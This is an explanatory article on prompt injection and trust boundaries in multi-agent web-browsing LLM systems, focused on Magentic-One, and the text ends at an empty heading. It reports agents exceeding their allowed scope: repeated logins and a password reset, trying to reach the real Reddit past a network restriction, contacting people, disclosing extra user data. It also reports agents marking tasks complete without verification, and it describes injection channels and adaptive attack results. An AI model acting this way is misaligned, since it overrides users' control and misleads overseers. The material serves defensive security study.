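# Prompt injection and trust boundaries in multi-agent LLM systems that browse the web

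## Why language models confuse web content with instructions

Prompt injection is a security weakness of software that uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such software gives a model instructions and material to work on, both as text. If an outsider has put instructions into the material, the model may follow those instead. This mattered less when models could only write replies. Developers now connect models to web browsers, mailboxes, files and payment systems, and some products split a job among several models, so that one reads web pages while another runs code.

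### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers build an agent by running the model in a loop and connecting it to tools, which are programs that search the web, send an email or delete a file. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment, keeps state from one turn to the next, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents.

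Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest decent hotel in Lisbon next weekend. The software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the user's request into one text. The model responds with a tool call, such as a web search. The software runs the search, appends the results to the text, and sends it all back to the model, whose next output may be a call to open one of the hotel pages. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The text the model receives at each step is the context, and the most it can take in at once is its context window. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write the rule for how the context grows as c_k = c_{k−1} ⊕ τ_k, meaning that the context after step k is the previous context with the record of the new turn appended.

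That rule never removes text. A hotel page that came in at step two is still there at step five, and the model processes it again each time it chooses an action. Wen and colleagues argue that this gives injected text several chances to work. On tasks four tool calls long, they found that attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the hostile text arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. This comparison is rough. An agent that has made its last call has no later call for an attacker to redirect, so the final zero may be close to automatic. Tasks in which hostile text arrives early may also differ from the rest in other ways.

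### One stream of text

The developer's instructions, the user's request and the hotel page all reach the model as one sequence. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this as a general feature of current agents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that there is no "data" or "instructions" inside a model, only a next token to predict.

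Older software had a similar problem, which engineers solved. Websites look up database records using a command language called SQL. If a programmer builds each command by inserting a visitor's input directly into its text, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL into the username box and make the database delete a table. Parameterised queries prevent this by having the programmer send the command with a placeholder and send the username separately. The database parses the command before filling in the placeholder, so it can only treat the visitor's input as a username, whatever it contains.

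Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the post that named the problem, wished that language models had one slot for instructions and other slots for data. A reader pointed out that an OpenAI model already had separate slots, and that attacks through the data slot still worked. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted to knowing how to beat SQL injection but not having a reliable way to beat prompt injection. In an April 2023 update to the original post, Willison called the two-slot idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

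Developers can supply instructions and web content separately, but the model processes both as one sequence of tokens. A developer can put quotation marks around a web page, wrap it in tags, or send it in a message labeled "tool result", but each of these markers also becomes tokens in that sequence. Training can make a model less likely to act on commands that follow such a marker, whereas a database cannot execute a query parameter at all. David C agrees that marking the data makes attacks harder, but still thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix like the one for SQL injection.

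A developer also cannot solve the problem by telling the model to disregard every instruction on a page, because ordinary pages are full of instructions that the agent needs. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. An agent that ignores this request cannot finish the purchase. They add that the same sentence may deserve trust in a site's own interface and none in a customer review further down the page. The agent therefore has to work out who wrote a given line and what that person is entitled to ask for.

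### Direct and indirect injection

In Willison's original case, the attacker and the user were the same person. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage, followed the instructions in the passage instead. This is direct prompt injection, in which someone types text that overrides the developer's instructions. It mostly harms the developer, as when Twitter users made a recruitment company's bot reveal its hidden prompt.

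In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves instructions in material that a model will later fetch while working for somebody else. The material can be a web page, an email or a file in a code repository. The researchers demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, and they found that text on the page affected the model even when the user could not see it.

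In this version, the attacker does not need an account on the victim's system or need to know who the victim is. The user makes an ordinary request, such as asking the agent to summarize a page or find a hotel. A single page can expose every agent that opens it to the attack.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect injection as influence beyond the authority granted to the content. A hotel may publish what it likes about itself, and its listed price should affect which hotel an agent picks, but it has no right to direct a guest's agent. The paper's experiments test cases close to this boundary. A provider's injected text left every fact about its product true and gained no new permissions, yet in one of three test environments it raised the rate at which simulated users authorised that product by an average of 77.4 percentage points. The size of the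 effect on real users is unknown. A check that looks only for forbidden actions would miss the injection in such a run.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers met this pattern long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the output file, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the bills.

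Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, its customer and its own licence, with no way to keep them apart. It was therefore a deputy that could be made to use authority from one source on a task from the other.

David C gives an everyday example. A recruiter has a language model score job applications against a list of requirements, and one applicant adds hidden text to a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The applicant has no say over who gets an interview, but can use the hidden text to exploit the screening system's influence over that decision.

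Hardy's solution for the compiler was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would write a customer's output through a capability supplied by the customer, who had none for the billing file. A language model has no comparable way to track whose authority is behind each sentence in its context. David C therefore calls it "inherently confusable" and advises designers to use ordinary, deterministic code to limit what the system can do, instead of relying on the model to distinguish between sources of instructions.

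Those limits belong at trust boundaries, the points where information passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. For a single agent, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the user, the model and the software that runs the tools as trusted, and everything the tools return as untrusted. The boundary then lies between the agent and the data it reads. A system with several agents has more boundaries, such as the one where a browsing agent reports to a planning agent and the one where the planning agent passes work to an agent that runs code.

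### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Attack success rate and utility are measures that recur throughout the research. Attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes correctly. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks, so attack success rate means little without utility.

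*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) describes a small demonstration with 30 hostile and 20 ordinary scenarios. Without any defence, a third of the attacks succeeded. Two pairs of defences each reduced that rate to zero. The agent completed all 20 ordinary tasks when the defences were a confirmation record that the model could not forge and strict limits on what each tool would accept, but it completed none when they were a stern warning in the prompt and a keyword filter. Yin built the test and it included only 20 ordinary tasks, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

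For larger comparisons, most researchers use AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated applications filled with dummy data. The agent receives a user task, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. The test plants text somewhere the agent will look and where an outsider could plausibly write. The text is meant to make the agent carry out the attacker's goal, called the injection task, such as sending the attacker money or a security code.

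| Suite | What the agent works with | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | Team messages, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Flights, hotels, restaurants, car hire | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Transactions and statements | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The first version of the benchmark had 97 user tasks, and pairing each with every injection task in its suite produced 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now over 900 pairs. Ordinary code scores each run by checking afterwards in the simulated world whether the email went out or the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well. They report utility with and without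 an attack. Under attack, a run counts only if the agent finishes the user's task without harmful side effects.

The 2024 scores are out of date, but one is still relevant to browsing. In the Slack suite, where the agent reads web pages, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest the rate was so high because the attacker controlled so much of what the tools returned.

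A fixed attack uses the same wording against every system. Adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence using knowledge of how it works or repeated trials against it, can succeed far more often. When CAISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo's Workspace suite, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held back during development. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Ma and colleagues also found that fixed tests often overstate how well a defence works, though some defences that restrict what an agent may do kept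 working in their trials.

Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. VentureBeat reported in 2026, from Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4.6, that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. If each attempt in the graphical setting had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attack would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 tries, so attacks probably succeeded easily in some scenarios and never in others.

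Newer models do much better. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 5, working as a browser agent, let through no attacks in 129 test scenarios. It also reported that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These results make the bleaker remarks of 2022 look too pessimistic about how often attacks would work. But they are measurements of behaviour, which give less assurance than the guarantee a parameterised query provides. Even if the 129 scenarios were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of around 2%, and that estimate would apply only to attackers like those in the test.

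Comparing such figures requires knowing who was attacking and how many attempts they had. Anthropic, for instance, has measured its browser extension against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The public test code for *SecPO* (2026), a training method against prompt injection, runs AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and a fixed attack across all four suites, but its adaptive attacks cover only 80 pairs and exclude the Banking suite. Averages over the four suites and over those 80 pairs are therefore not interchangeable.

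AgentDojo's tasks are also easier on defences than real work would be. Li and colleagues count only 6 of the 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan after seeing a tool's output, and the average task takes about three and a half steps. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan, or by discarding anything on a page that resembles an instruction. Li and colleagues built 60 longer tasks that require the agent to replan and to use helpful instructions from third parties. Almost all of the ten defences they tried either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Both benchmarks mainly test a single agent reading hostile data, and do little to measure what happens when that agent reports to another.

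## How an orchestrator delegates to browser, file and code agents

Many systems that browse the web divide the work among several agents. One of them, the orchestrator, holds the user's task, makes the plan and decides which other agent acts next. It calls workers, each of which does one kind of job and reports back. These workers include browser agents, which open and act on web pages, and executors, which run code or shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

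Magentic-One, which Microsoft Research released with its code in November 2024, is among the best documented of these systems. It consists of an orchestrator and four workers (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). The language models used in the paper are long out of date, but Microsoft still offers the same way of delegating in its current software, and security researchers have since used Magentic-One as a target.

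### The workers and their tools

| Worker | Job | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSurfer | Browser agent | Visit addresses, search, scroll, click, type, summarize a page or answer questions about it | One action per request |
| FileSurfer | File reader | List folders and preview PDFs, Office documents, images, audio and video | Cannot change files |
| Coder | Programmer | Write and debug Python programs, analyse what other agents have collected | Leaves running the code to ComputerTerminal |
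| ComputerTerminal | Executor | Run the Coder's programs and shell commands, install new software libraries | Contains no language model |

Fourney and colleagues compare working with WebSurfer, the browser agent, to telephone technical support. The orchestrator decides what to do but cannot operate the page, so it sends WebSurfer an instruction in ordinary language. WebSurfer turns the instruction into a single action, then returns a screenshot and a written description of the page's new state. It can also answer a question from a whole document, which saves the orchestrator from sending repeated commands to scroll down. The orchestrator then relies on WebSurfer's account of the page without reading the full text.

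Unlike the other agents, ComputerTerminal has no model to judge whether a command makes sense. It runs the code or command it receives. Persuasive text has no effect on it, but it also can't reject a command, so the Coder or the orchestrator has to make any judgement beforehand.

The orchestrator and the other three workers can share one model. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.teams.magentic_one* passes the same model connection to all of them, so they differ in their instructions and tools.

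### Two loops and two ledgers

The orchestrator works in two nested loops. The outer loop maintains a task ledger, which serves as short-term memory for the whole task. When a request arrives, the orchestrator lists the facts it already has, the facts to look up, the facts it can derive by calculation or reasoning, and some educated guesses. These guesses draw on the model's training and may be wrong, but agents may fall back on them if they get stuck or run out of time.

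The orchestrator then reads a description of each worker and writes a plan in ordinary language that assigns a worker to each step. Agents don't have to follow the plan, which Fourney and colleagues describe as a hint, similar to asking a model to think step by step before it answers. Magentic-One's orchestrator writes the plan before any agent has opened a web page, but pages can still change the system's course because the orchestrator decides again at every step what to do next.

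Those choices happen in the inner loop. In each round the orchestrator fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

1. Has the team fully satisfied the request?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction or question should that agent receive?

The model answers the progress ledger's questions from the task ledger and the conversation so far, including the workers' reports. Ordinary code checks only the form of the answers. In Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._magentic_one._magentic_one_group_chat*, the run stops with an error if the progress ledger lacks a required entry or names a next worker that does not exist. The check does not catch the choice of an existing worker that should not act at that point.

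The orchestrator also keeps a stall counter, which goes up by one when the team is repeating itself or making no progress. A diagram in Fourney and colleagues' shorter account on Microsoft's website shows the inner loop ending once the count passes two. The orchestrator then reviews what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. All the agents clear their contexts after each change of plan. The released code allows three stalls by default and limits the run to 20 turns.

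The loops end when the orchestrator judges the task complete or the team reaches a limit. The orchestrator then reviews the transcript and the ledger and gives the user a final answer or, if it can't, its best guess.

### A harmless task, message by message

Suppose a user wants a spreadsheet of three museums' opening hours, taken from the museums' own websites. This example is invented but follows the published design, and nobody in it means any harm.

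The orchestrator starts by filling in the task ledger. It lists the museums' names as known facts and their opening hours as facts to look up. It could also record a guess that each museum closes one day a week. The plan sends WebSurfer to the three sites, then has the Coder write a program that creates the spreadsheet and ComputerTerminal run it. FileSurfer can't create the spreadsheet because it can only read files. Even this small task therefore needs ComputerTerminal, the only worker that can run arbitrary commands.

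| Turns | Worker | Job | Content returned | Status reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | WebSurfer | Open the first museum's site, go to the visitor page, read the hours | Tuesday to Sunday, 10:00 to 18:00 | Hours found |
| 4–6 | WebSurfer | Do the same at the second museum | Daily, 9:00 to 17:00 | Hours found |
| 7 | WebSurfer | Open the third museum's site | None | Page did not load |
| 8–10 | WebSurfer | Search for the museum's current address, open it, read the hours | Wednesday to Monday, 11:00 to 19:00 | Hours found |
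| 11 | Coder | Write a program that saves the hours in a spreadsheet | The program | Ready to run |
| 12 | ComputerTerminal | Run the program | Name of the new file | Finished without errors |
| 13 | FileSurfer | Open the spreadsheet | Three rows of hours | File opened |

Each museum takes several turns because WebSurfer performs one action per request. The orchestrator answers its five questions again between turns. After turn 6, it finds the request incomplete, sees good progress and no repetition, picks WebSurfer to act next, and instructs it to open the third site. The failure at turn 7 adds one to the stall counter if the orchestrator judges that the team made no progress. One stall is not enough to trigger a new plan, so the orchestrator tries another way of reaching the site. After turn 13, it judges the request satisfied and tells the user where to find the file.

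At turn 11, text from three outside websites becomes part of a program, which the executor runs at turn 12. This is harmless if the text contains only genuine opening hours.

If the third site had stayed out of reach, the counter would eventually have forced a new plan, and the workers would have lost their records of the pages they had visited. In the single-agent loop of Wen and colleagues, by contrast, nothing ever leaves the context. The hours of the first two museums could survive the reset because the orchestrator first records what it has learned in the task ledger. But if it had recorded a wrong closing time there as a verified fact, that mistake would survive too, and the page needed to correct it would no longer be in any worker's context.

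### What a worker found and how the job went

The last two columns of the table separate the content a worker returns from its status report, in which it reports success, an error or a needed next step. In the museum task, the orchestrator chooses its next call based on the status reports. Changing the first museum's closing time from 18:00 to 20:00 would alter one cell of the spreadsheet but not the sequence of calls, whereas if the third site had loaded at turn 7, the search at turn 8 would not have happened. Three of the orchestrator's five questions concern completion, repetition and progress, and its choice of the next agent depends heavily on those answers.

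An agent's status report can be hard to separate from the content it has read. If a museum publishes its hours only in a PDF, for example, the orchestrator has a good reason to call FileSurfer next. But WebSurfer can only report this by reading the museum's page, so whoever wrote the page has influenced the status report. An error message from ComputerTerminal, by contrast, comes from an attempt to run the program.

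Some designs at least give status a field of its own. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, run several Magentic-One teams on the same task at once. When team *i* has worked on task *q* with plan *p_i*, it returns three things:

(s_i, a_i, l_i) = f_i(q, p_i)

Here *s_i* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *a_i* is the answer, and *l_i* is a log of the team's steps. After a failure, a central manager stores the plan and its log in a shared memory *M*, then generates a new plan from the task and that memory, *p_i′ = π(q, M)*. In one mode, the run ends for all teams as soon as one returns an answer.

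The digit *s_i* therefore determines whether a team gets a new plan, whatever the team's answer contains. A digit carries much less information than a paragraph of prose, but text the team read on the web can still reach the manager through the log, which the manager uses when it writes the new plan. The team also sets its own *s_i*, so if its agents misjudge their success, the manager receives a correctly formatted but wrong digit.

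The published description of Magentic-One mentions no such digit for its own workers. WebSurfer returns a screenshot and a description, which the orchestrator's model has to use to work out what the hours are and whether the job is done. When Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the causes of failure in their logs, the second most common label was for tasks that the agents had marked complete without enough checking. A model chose and applied the labels, so the exact ranking may not mean much.

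Message formats do not necessarily help here. *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba framework in which each message carries the sender's name, a role, the content and optional metadata. A browser agent's message about a museum carries the agent's name, even if the museum wrote most of the words. Developers could use the metadata to record success or the original source, but the basic format requires neither.

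Having ordinary code choose the next agent doesn't solve the problem either if that code reads free text, because the content still determines which agent runs, even when the rule is predictable. AutoGen, the Microsoft framework on which Magentic-One runs, has an experimental feature that lets developers draw a graph of agents and attach conditions to the connections. According to Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams*, a condition can be a string, in which case the connected agent runs next if the last agent's message contains that string. If a developer uses "closed" to mean that the browser session has ended, a report that a museum is closed on Mondays would trigger the same branch.

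### Other ways of choosing the next agent

A system's control flow is the order in which it calls its agents and tools. Frameworks differ in who or what determines this order, and many offer several options.

The simplest way to choose the next agent is a fixed rotation. AutoGen's round-robin team calls its agents in a set order and publishes each message to all of them. A web page can't change which agent goes next, but it can affect what an agent does on its turn. The order also can't adapt to the task. In the museum task, a strict rotation would call the Coder after the first page had opened, before any agent had found opening hours.

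Two other frameworks have used fixed sequences in more practical ways. MetaGPT, first published in 2023, models a software company in which work passes from a product manager to an architect to an engineer. CrewAI has offered both a sequential process, in which agents complete listed tasks in order, and a hierarchical one, in which a manager agent assigns the work.

MetaGPT divides its agents by job title, which also affects which agents have access to which tools. Fourney and colleagues preferred to divide Magentic-One by tool, since a researcher and a data analyst may both need a browser or the ability to write code. Their reasons were reuse and simplicity, but the division also helps with security, because a developer has fewer places to watch if only one agent has a browser and only one can run commands.

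A selector replaces the fixed order with a model that reads the conversation and chooses the next agent. AutoGen has a team of this type, and AG2, a framework that grew out of AutoGen, has an "auto" mode in which an internal agent makes the choice. A selector handles the museum task far better than a rotation because it can keep choosing the browser agent until that agent has collected all the hours. But it keeps no plan or record of progress beyond the conversation.

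Magentic-One's ledgers add both. To test their value, Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with AutoGen's simpler group chat, which only chose the next speaker. Performance on a set of general-assistant tasks fell by 31%. This gives developers a good reason to want ledgers, but ledgers do not change what a worker's message can influence, because in both designs a model reads text from the workers and then names the next agent.

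Some systems split the orchestrator's job among several agents. *Autonoma* (Reda, Yasser and El-Metwally, 2026) describes a coordinator that receives the request, a planner that breaks it into steps, and a supervisor that assigns each step to a worker. The workers include a browser agent, a coder, a file manager and an agent with full control of the desktop. The supervisor reviews their results before assigning the next step or declaring the job finished. LangManus, an open-source project from 2025, used much the same set of agents. The planner in such a system may never read a web page, but the supervisor, which calls the workers, reads what they return from one.

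In another arrangement, a lead agent treats other agents as tools. It calls a worker as it would call a search function and gets a result back. Pantheon's *Team* lists this as one of several team types. Agent-E, a web agent from 2024, has a similar structure, in which a planner gives subtasks to a browser-navigation agent. The worker may go through a dozen pages, but the lead agent needs to receive only the summary, which keeps a lot of page text out of its context. However, the summary's wording may come largely from those pages, even though it arrives as the result of a tool call that the lead agent itself made.

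| Way of choosing | What picks the next agent | Can a worker's message change the choice? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | The developer's sequence | No | AutoGen round robin, CrewAI's sequential process, MetaGPT |
| Graph with text conditions | Code that looks for a string in the last message | Yes, among the connections the developer drew | AutoGen's graph feature |
| Selector | A model that reads the conversation | Yes | AutoGen's selector, AG2's "auto" mode |
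| Orchestrator with ledgers or a plan | A model that reads the plan and the workers' reports | Yes | Magentic-One, Autonoma, LangManus, CrewAI's hierarchical process |
| Agents as tools | The lead agent's model | Yes | Pantheon, Agent-E |

Fourney and colleagues also mention two arrangements they did not use. In the first, there is no orchestrator, and each agent decides which agent takes over. In the second, the orchestrator writes its plan as a program and follows it strictly. Some later defences against prompt injection rely on this idea.

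*Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a single agent with a browser, a search tool, a file viewer and a shell. The agent matched or beat published specialist systems, some of them multi-agent, on three sets of tasks. This weakens the case that a browsing assistant needs several agents to be capable, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of agents, since the systems also ran on different language models. From a security standpoint, a single agent is easier to describe but harder to divide, because the text of every page it opens enters the same context it uses to choose shell commands. In a multi-agent system, a developer could put a check on the messages between agents.

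### The frameworks in late 2026

Microsoft no longer develops AutoGen. When it introduced a successor, Agent Framework, it promised to keep providing bug fixes and security patches for AutoGen, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. The project's front page, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, now describes it as community managed and directs new users to Agent Framework. Anyone still running Magentic-One on AutoGen probably can't count on Microsoft for fixes.

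The design has outlasted the framework. Microsoft declared five patterns stable for Python and .NET in *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (8 July 2026). Two are sequential and concurrent work. In the third, group chat, a manager moderates the conversation, and in the fourth, handoff, control passes from one specialist to another. The fifth, "magentic", has a manager that plans, assigns work, checks a progress ledger after each round and replans when the team stalls. Developers limit the rounds, stalls and resets, and the manager decides everything within those limits.

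The standard magentic manager uses prompts from the 2024 paper, according to Microsoft's documentation. Developers now define their own worker agents, though, and Microsoft cautions that nobody has tested how well the pattern performs outside the original team of four. Results from attacks on Magentic-One are therefore some evidence of how current managers choose the next agent, but weaker evidence of what happens afterwards, which depends on the tools each developer provides. Developers can also have a person approve or revise the plan before work begins, although the manager can still depart from it later.

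### What the agents did without an attacker

Fourney and colleagues saw their agents take risky steps while working on ordinary test tasks. In one case, a setup error prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. In another, the agents noticed that a discussion site built for the tests was not the real Reddit and tried to go to the real one, and only a network restriction stopped them. They also accepted cookie notices and terms of service without asking anyone.

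In a handful of cases, the agents tried to recruit people. They attempted to post on social media and email textbook authors, and once drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. They failed because they lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them.

These incidents fit the way the loops work. The orchestrator treats a failed login as a lack of progress, and it is instructed to respond by trying again and then trying something different, such as resetting the password. None of the five questions is about whether the user would approve of the next step. Fourney and colleagues do not report how often such behaviour occurred overall, and current models may show more restraint. But the orchestrator is still designed to respond to an obstacle with a new plan, and a web page can present an obstacle without containing any instructions.

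The agents were just as persistent when the researchers removed some of them to measure how much each contributed. Without the Coder and ComputerTerminal, the team had FileSurfer read a program and predict its output. Without FileSurfer, the agents looked for an online PDF viewer. This was a clever way to answer a test question, but with a confidential document it could have meant uploading the file to a stranger's website.

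Fourney and colleagues conclude that agents must operate under maximum oversight and a strict principle of least privilege, meaning that each has only the access its job requires. For the museum task, WebSurfer would need a search engine and three public websites, but no logged-in accounts. ComputerTerminal would need write access to one folder and no internet access.

The released code leaves approval and isolation largely to the developer. Unless someone supplies an approval function, the Coder's programs run without approval. If the developer hasn't chosen where code should run, the software looks for Docker, which isolates programs from the rest of the machine. If Docker is missing, the software prints a warning and runs the code directly on the user's computer. Microsoft has since deprecated leaving that choice to the software. Its documentation also warns that Magentic-One may be vulnerable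 to prompt injection from web pages, although Microsoft's own testers had reported before release that the design did not increase the risk of such attacks.

Least privilege has to cover what an agent can reach as well as what it has permission to use. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave web agents forms with a required field that the user had not filled in. The missing information was available in places such as the user's files or logged-in account. The forms contained no injected commands, only ordinary requests and guidance. Agents, including Agent-E, often retrieved the information and submitted more than the task needed. When the researchers told the agents to observe least privilege, unauthorised disclosure still occurred in 77% of completed tasks, and task completion fell to 30%. Checking each field just before submission removed over 96% of the disclosures without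 lowering task success further.

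## Where web content enters the agents' loops

A single web page can contain text from many people. A museum's visitor page, for example, might have opening hours from the museum, a banner from an advertiser and reviews from visitors. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to control a site to put instructions on it. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) lists comments, reviews, forum posts, advertisements, emails and shared documents as places where an outsider can leave instructions for an agent.

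### What the browser agent reads and passes on

Some browser agents read the browser's internal record of a page's text, links and buttons, and can miss words that appear only inside an image. Others work from screenshots and can read those words, but not text outside the visible part of the page. Shapira and colleagues note that combining the two methods makes an agent more flexible but gives an attacker more ways to exploit it.

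Magentic-One's WebSurfer combines screenshots with text from the page. Before each action, it takes a screenshot and draws numbered boxes around the links, buttons and form fields. Its model receives this picture and a list of the elements' names, which come from the site. In the late 2024 version of Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.agents.web_surfer._multimodal_web_surfer*, the list also includes elements above and below the visible area, so the model receives the label of a button at the foot of the page before WebSurfer scrolls down to it.

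After the action, ordinary code assembles WebSurfer's reply. In that version, the reply contains the new page's title and address, a description of the action, a screenshot and all the text recognised in the screenshot. It also contains the page's metadata, which sites supply for search engines and other software and browsers don't normally display. The "written description" that the orchestrator receives is therefore largely the site's own words. WebSurfer's model chose its action based on the previous page, so the orchestrator can be the first agent to make a decision based on the new one.

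Microsoft's later documentation, *autogen_ext.agents.web_surfer*, lists the page's inner text as part of the reply. Inner text can include hidden instructions that a person could not see in a screenshot. It leaves out elements that the site has set not to display, but it includes text placed beyond the edge of the screen or coloured to match the background.

WebSurfer also types queries into a search engine and returns the results page like any other page. Site owners write much of the text in those results and compete to rank highly, so they can affect which page WebSurfer opens next even before it visits their site.

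### Files, errors and program output

When WebSurfer downloads a file, it reports the file's location and its name, which the site suggests. FileSurfer then reads the contents. It converts documents to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists, and transcribes speech from audio files. Fourney and colleagues point out that the conversion discards a document's visual style and layout. An agent reading the result cannot tell that a sentence was in tiny or white print.

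Error messages can come from the browser or from the site. If WebSurfer hits a fault, such as a page that takes too long to load, it replies with the software's error message. But a site can also serve an ordinary page that says a login has expired or the opening hours have changed. The browser loads this page normally, and WebSurfer passes on its text. The orchestrator receives text from WebSurfer in both cases, but only the browser fault is something the software observed. A site can therefore supply part of the status report by writing its own error message.

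Some web content never passes through WebSurfer. ComputerTerminal can download software libraries, and a program written by the Coder can fetch data if it has network access. The program's printed output goes back to the orchestrator and, when something fails, to the Coder for debugging.

In the museum task, the entry points lead to these readers:

| Entry point | First reader | Next reader | What it can influence |
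|---|---|---|---|
| Search results for the third museum | WebSurfer | Orchestrator | Which site the agents accept as the museum's |
| Text of a visitor page, including reviews | WebSurfer | Orchestrator, then Coder | The hours in the spreadsheet and the text of the program |
| Names of links and buttons | WebSurfer | Orchestrator, after a click | Where WebSurfer clicks |
| Screenshot, including advertisements | WebSurfer | Orchestrator | Where WebSurfer clicks and what the page appears to be |
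| PDF of opening hours | FileSurfer | Orchestrator, then Coder | The hours, and whether the agents look for another file |
| Error page written by the third site | WebSurfer | Orchestrator | The stall counter, the next search and any new plan |
| Output of the spreadsheet program | Orchestrator | Coder, if the program failed | Whether the Coder rewrites the program and whether the task looks finished |

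### Why a summary keeps a page's influence

When WebSurfer summarizes a page, the orchestrator receives text written by WebSurfer's model instead of the site's own wording, but the site can still influence what the orchestrator does next. For example, if a museum publishes its hours only in a PDF, its page leads the orchestrator to call FileSurfer, however WebSurfer words the report.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) defines this kind of influence by cause. Data passes its label, a record of its source, to new data if its content causally contributes to the new data. In explicit propagation, a later action contains some of the source's content, even if a model has paraphrased or translated it. In implicit influence, the source affects which action the agent takes, but its content doesn't appear in that action. To detect implicit influence, the researchers remove the suspect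 source or replace it with neutral text, then check whether the agent would still have taken the action. In one of their test cases, built on AutoGen, a poisoned search result led the agent to send its research to an outside address when it would normally have run code.

A filter that searches later messages for phrases from the page would miss many such cases. Cai and colleagues built an auditing program that compares meanings and tests causes. On their own set of 400 scenarios, it scored 0.93 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, against 0.52 for an earlier system that tracked labels and tool paths. The program examines logs after a run, so it doesn't stop an action by itself. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, likewise concludes from other defences that the danger lies in influence as well as in content.

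Summarizing can also erase the record of who said what. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) studied coding agents that summarize a long conversation and then discard the original. Five programs turned the conversation into plain text before summarizing it, and text planted in a file or web page ended up in the summary as an instruction from the user 87–100% of the time. This never happened in four programs that kept each message's sender in a separate field. Dabirsiaghi staged most of the conversations, but the difference between the two groups shows that this failure depends on the surrounding code as well as on the model.

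### How content outlasts the page

WebSurfer drops old screenshots when it prepares its model's next input but keeps the text of earlier messages. A misleading sentence from a page can therefore affect a choice several turns after the browser has left that page.

A false statement in the task ledger remains there even after a change of plan clears the workers' contexts. Web content can also alter the ledger's educated guesses, which the orchestrator updates as new information arrives. The ledger has no category for recording which website an entry came from.

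Downloads can also remain after a reset. In the 2024 code, resetting WebSurfer clears its conversation and returns the browser to its start page, but doesn't delete the files it has saved, so FileSurfer could open the same PDF again under the new plan.

### What happens when someone corrupts the plan

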